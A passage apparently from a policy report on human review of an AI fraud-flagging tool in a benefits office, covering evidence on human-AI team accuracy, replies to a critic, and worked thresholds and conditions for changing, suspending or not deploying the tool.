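| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Against the better of the two, where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| Against the better of the two, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |

People with AI did better than people without it, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The last two rows are more useful to an office. In one set of experiments, an AI sorted pictures of birds with 73% accuracy and people with 81%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI also scored 73% but people only 55%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI. Neither explanations nor confidence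 figures made a significant difference.

These results come from experiments that predate today's AI systems and tested a different arrangement from a review queue. In most of them, the person and the AI judged the same cases on much the same task, whereas a benefits reviewer has documents that the tool was not given. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the work, and their small average gain (*g* = 0.22) could easily be due to chance.

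Later work, such as *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* and the 2024 Spanish experiment on judging before seeing the AI's output, looks more closely at how people use the AI. It doesn't overturn the meta-analysis, but it suggests that the meta-analysis's average combines good and bad arrangements.

### Replies to Green

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), the paper by Sterz and others that is the source of the four requirements for an effective overseer, accepts that the evidence is mixed and responds by setting out what oversight needs in order to work. On this view, Green's evidence shows that many arrangements fail to meet those conditions, but it doesn't show that none could.

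Dedyaev replies that it matters at what stage the person comes in. He accepts Green's criticism where officials only approve a finished output. In Allegheny, by contrast, staff use the score as one input to a decision they make themselves, and he credits this with helping to keep the system from becoming more punitive. Allegheny is a single case, and we can't tell from override rates whether the overrides were right. The separate study of the tool's faulty scores is better evidence, because workers in that study rejected wrong labels more often than correct ones.

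The benefits office example also supports keeping the human check, because the good reviewer would cut the number of honest claimants facing inquiries from 4,950 to 495. Green doesn't propose removing the check either. He wants agencies, before using the tool, to justify it, show by experiment that staff can oversee it, and get public approval. He suggests starting with laboratory tests on members of the public, then testing the officials who will do the job.

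Good results on the tests in this section would answer his first charge, but no result could answer the second. If a tool shouldn't exist, perhaps because it makes mass surveillance practical, excellent reviewers would only make it look more respectable.

### When to change the threshold, suspend the tool or not deploy it

The office can use its 33% threshold for opening an inquiry as a stopping rule. If fewer than 33% of the flags that reviewers confirm turn out to be fraud, the office's own threshold implies that the inquiries do more harm than good.

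| Situation | Frauds confirmed | Honest claims confirmed | Share fraudulent | Above 33%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reviewers, all flags | 720 | 495 | 59% | Yes |
| Good reviewers, lower band only | 180 | 396 | 31% | No |
| Compliant reviewers, all flags | 784 | 4,455 | 15% | No |
| Good reviewers, if one claim in 1,000 were fraudulent | 72 | 500 | 13% | No |

**Changing the threshold.** Reviewing the lower band fails even with good reviewers. If the office ignored the band, it would miss 200 frauds, which it considers as bad as 400 needless inquiries. Reviewing the band is as bad as 436 needless inquiries (396 actual ones plus 20 missed frauds) and takes 1,733 hours of work. The office should raise the threshold to 0.85 or tell reviewers to demand stronger evidence in this band. Equally skilled reviewers using the best criterion would confirm about 130 of the frauds and 59 honest claims.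 That is much better than ignoring the band, if the office can spare the hours.

**Suspending the tool.** The office should stop sending new flags to reviewers if any of these happens:

- The whole 95% interval for the share of confirmed flags that are fraudulent is below 33%. An audit that found 30 frauds in 200 confirmed flags would meet this condition, with an interval of 11% to 21%.
- The interval for the team's *d′* includes zero after at least 50 seeded flags of each kind, which means that nobody can show that the review separates true flags from false ones.
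- Reviewers have less than half the time that the trial showed they need, and the backlog is still growing after a month.
- Honest claimants in one group face clearly more needless inquiries than those in another, and neither a new threshold nor a change in the review removes the gap.

If one fault explains the wrong flags, the office can suspend only that type of flag, as rule 9 allows. The numbers in the second and third conditions are suggestions, and an office should set its own before it has results to defend.

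When the good reviewer confirms a flag, the odds of fraud are multiplied by nine. For those odds to end above 1 to 2, they must start above 1 to 18, which means more than 5.3% of the tool's flags must be correct. A tool that falls short of this in a trial shouldn't go live, unless a test shows that the office's reviewers are better than the good reviewer. The office should also refuse a tool if reviewers can't get evidence that the model didn't use, if the claimant would be harmed before the review is finished, or if nobody will pay for audits.

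Instead, the office can sometimes change what a flag leads to. Los Angeles County uses risk predictions to offer help to people who may become homeless, so a wrong prediction may give someone assistance they didn't need. Dedyaev found no shift towards punishment there in four years.

Suspending the tool means catching less fraud. Good reviewers catch 720 frauds with it, while 5,750 claims picked at random would contain only about 58. Managers will therefore be tempted to wait for one more audit before suspending it. In New York, the Comptroller's audit strongly criticized the fraud-detection system but was not binding, and the system stayed in use. The benefits office should write down its conditions for suspension before launch and have the official who receives fault reports, who works outside the fraud team, apply them. The tool should also switch off automatically if a year passes without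 a completed audit.

When the office stops using the tool, reviewers can still act on tip-offs and ordinary checks. The office should withdraw the flags that nobody has reviewed, recheck open inquiries that began with flags affected by the same fault, and tell everyone who received flags which ones are no longer valid.
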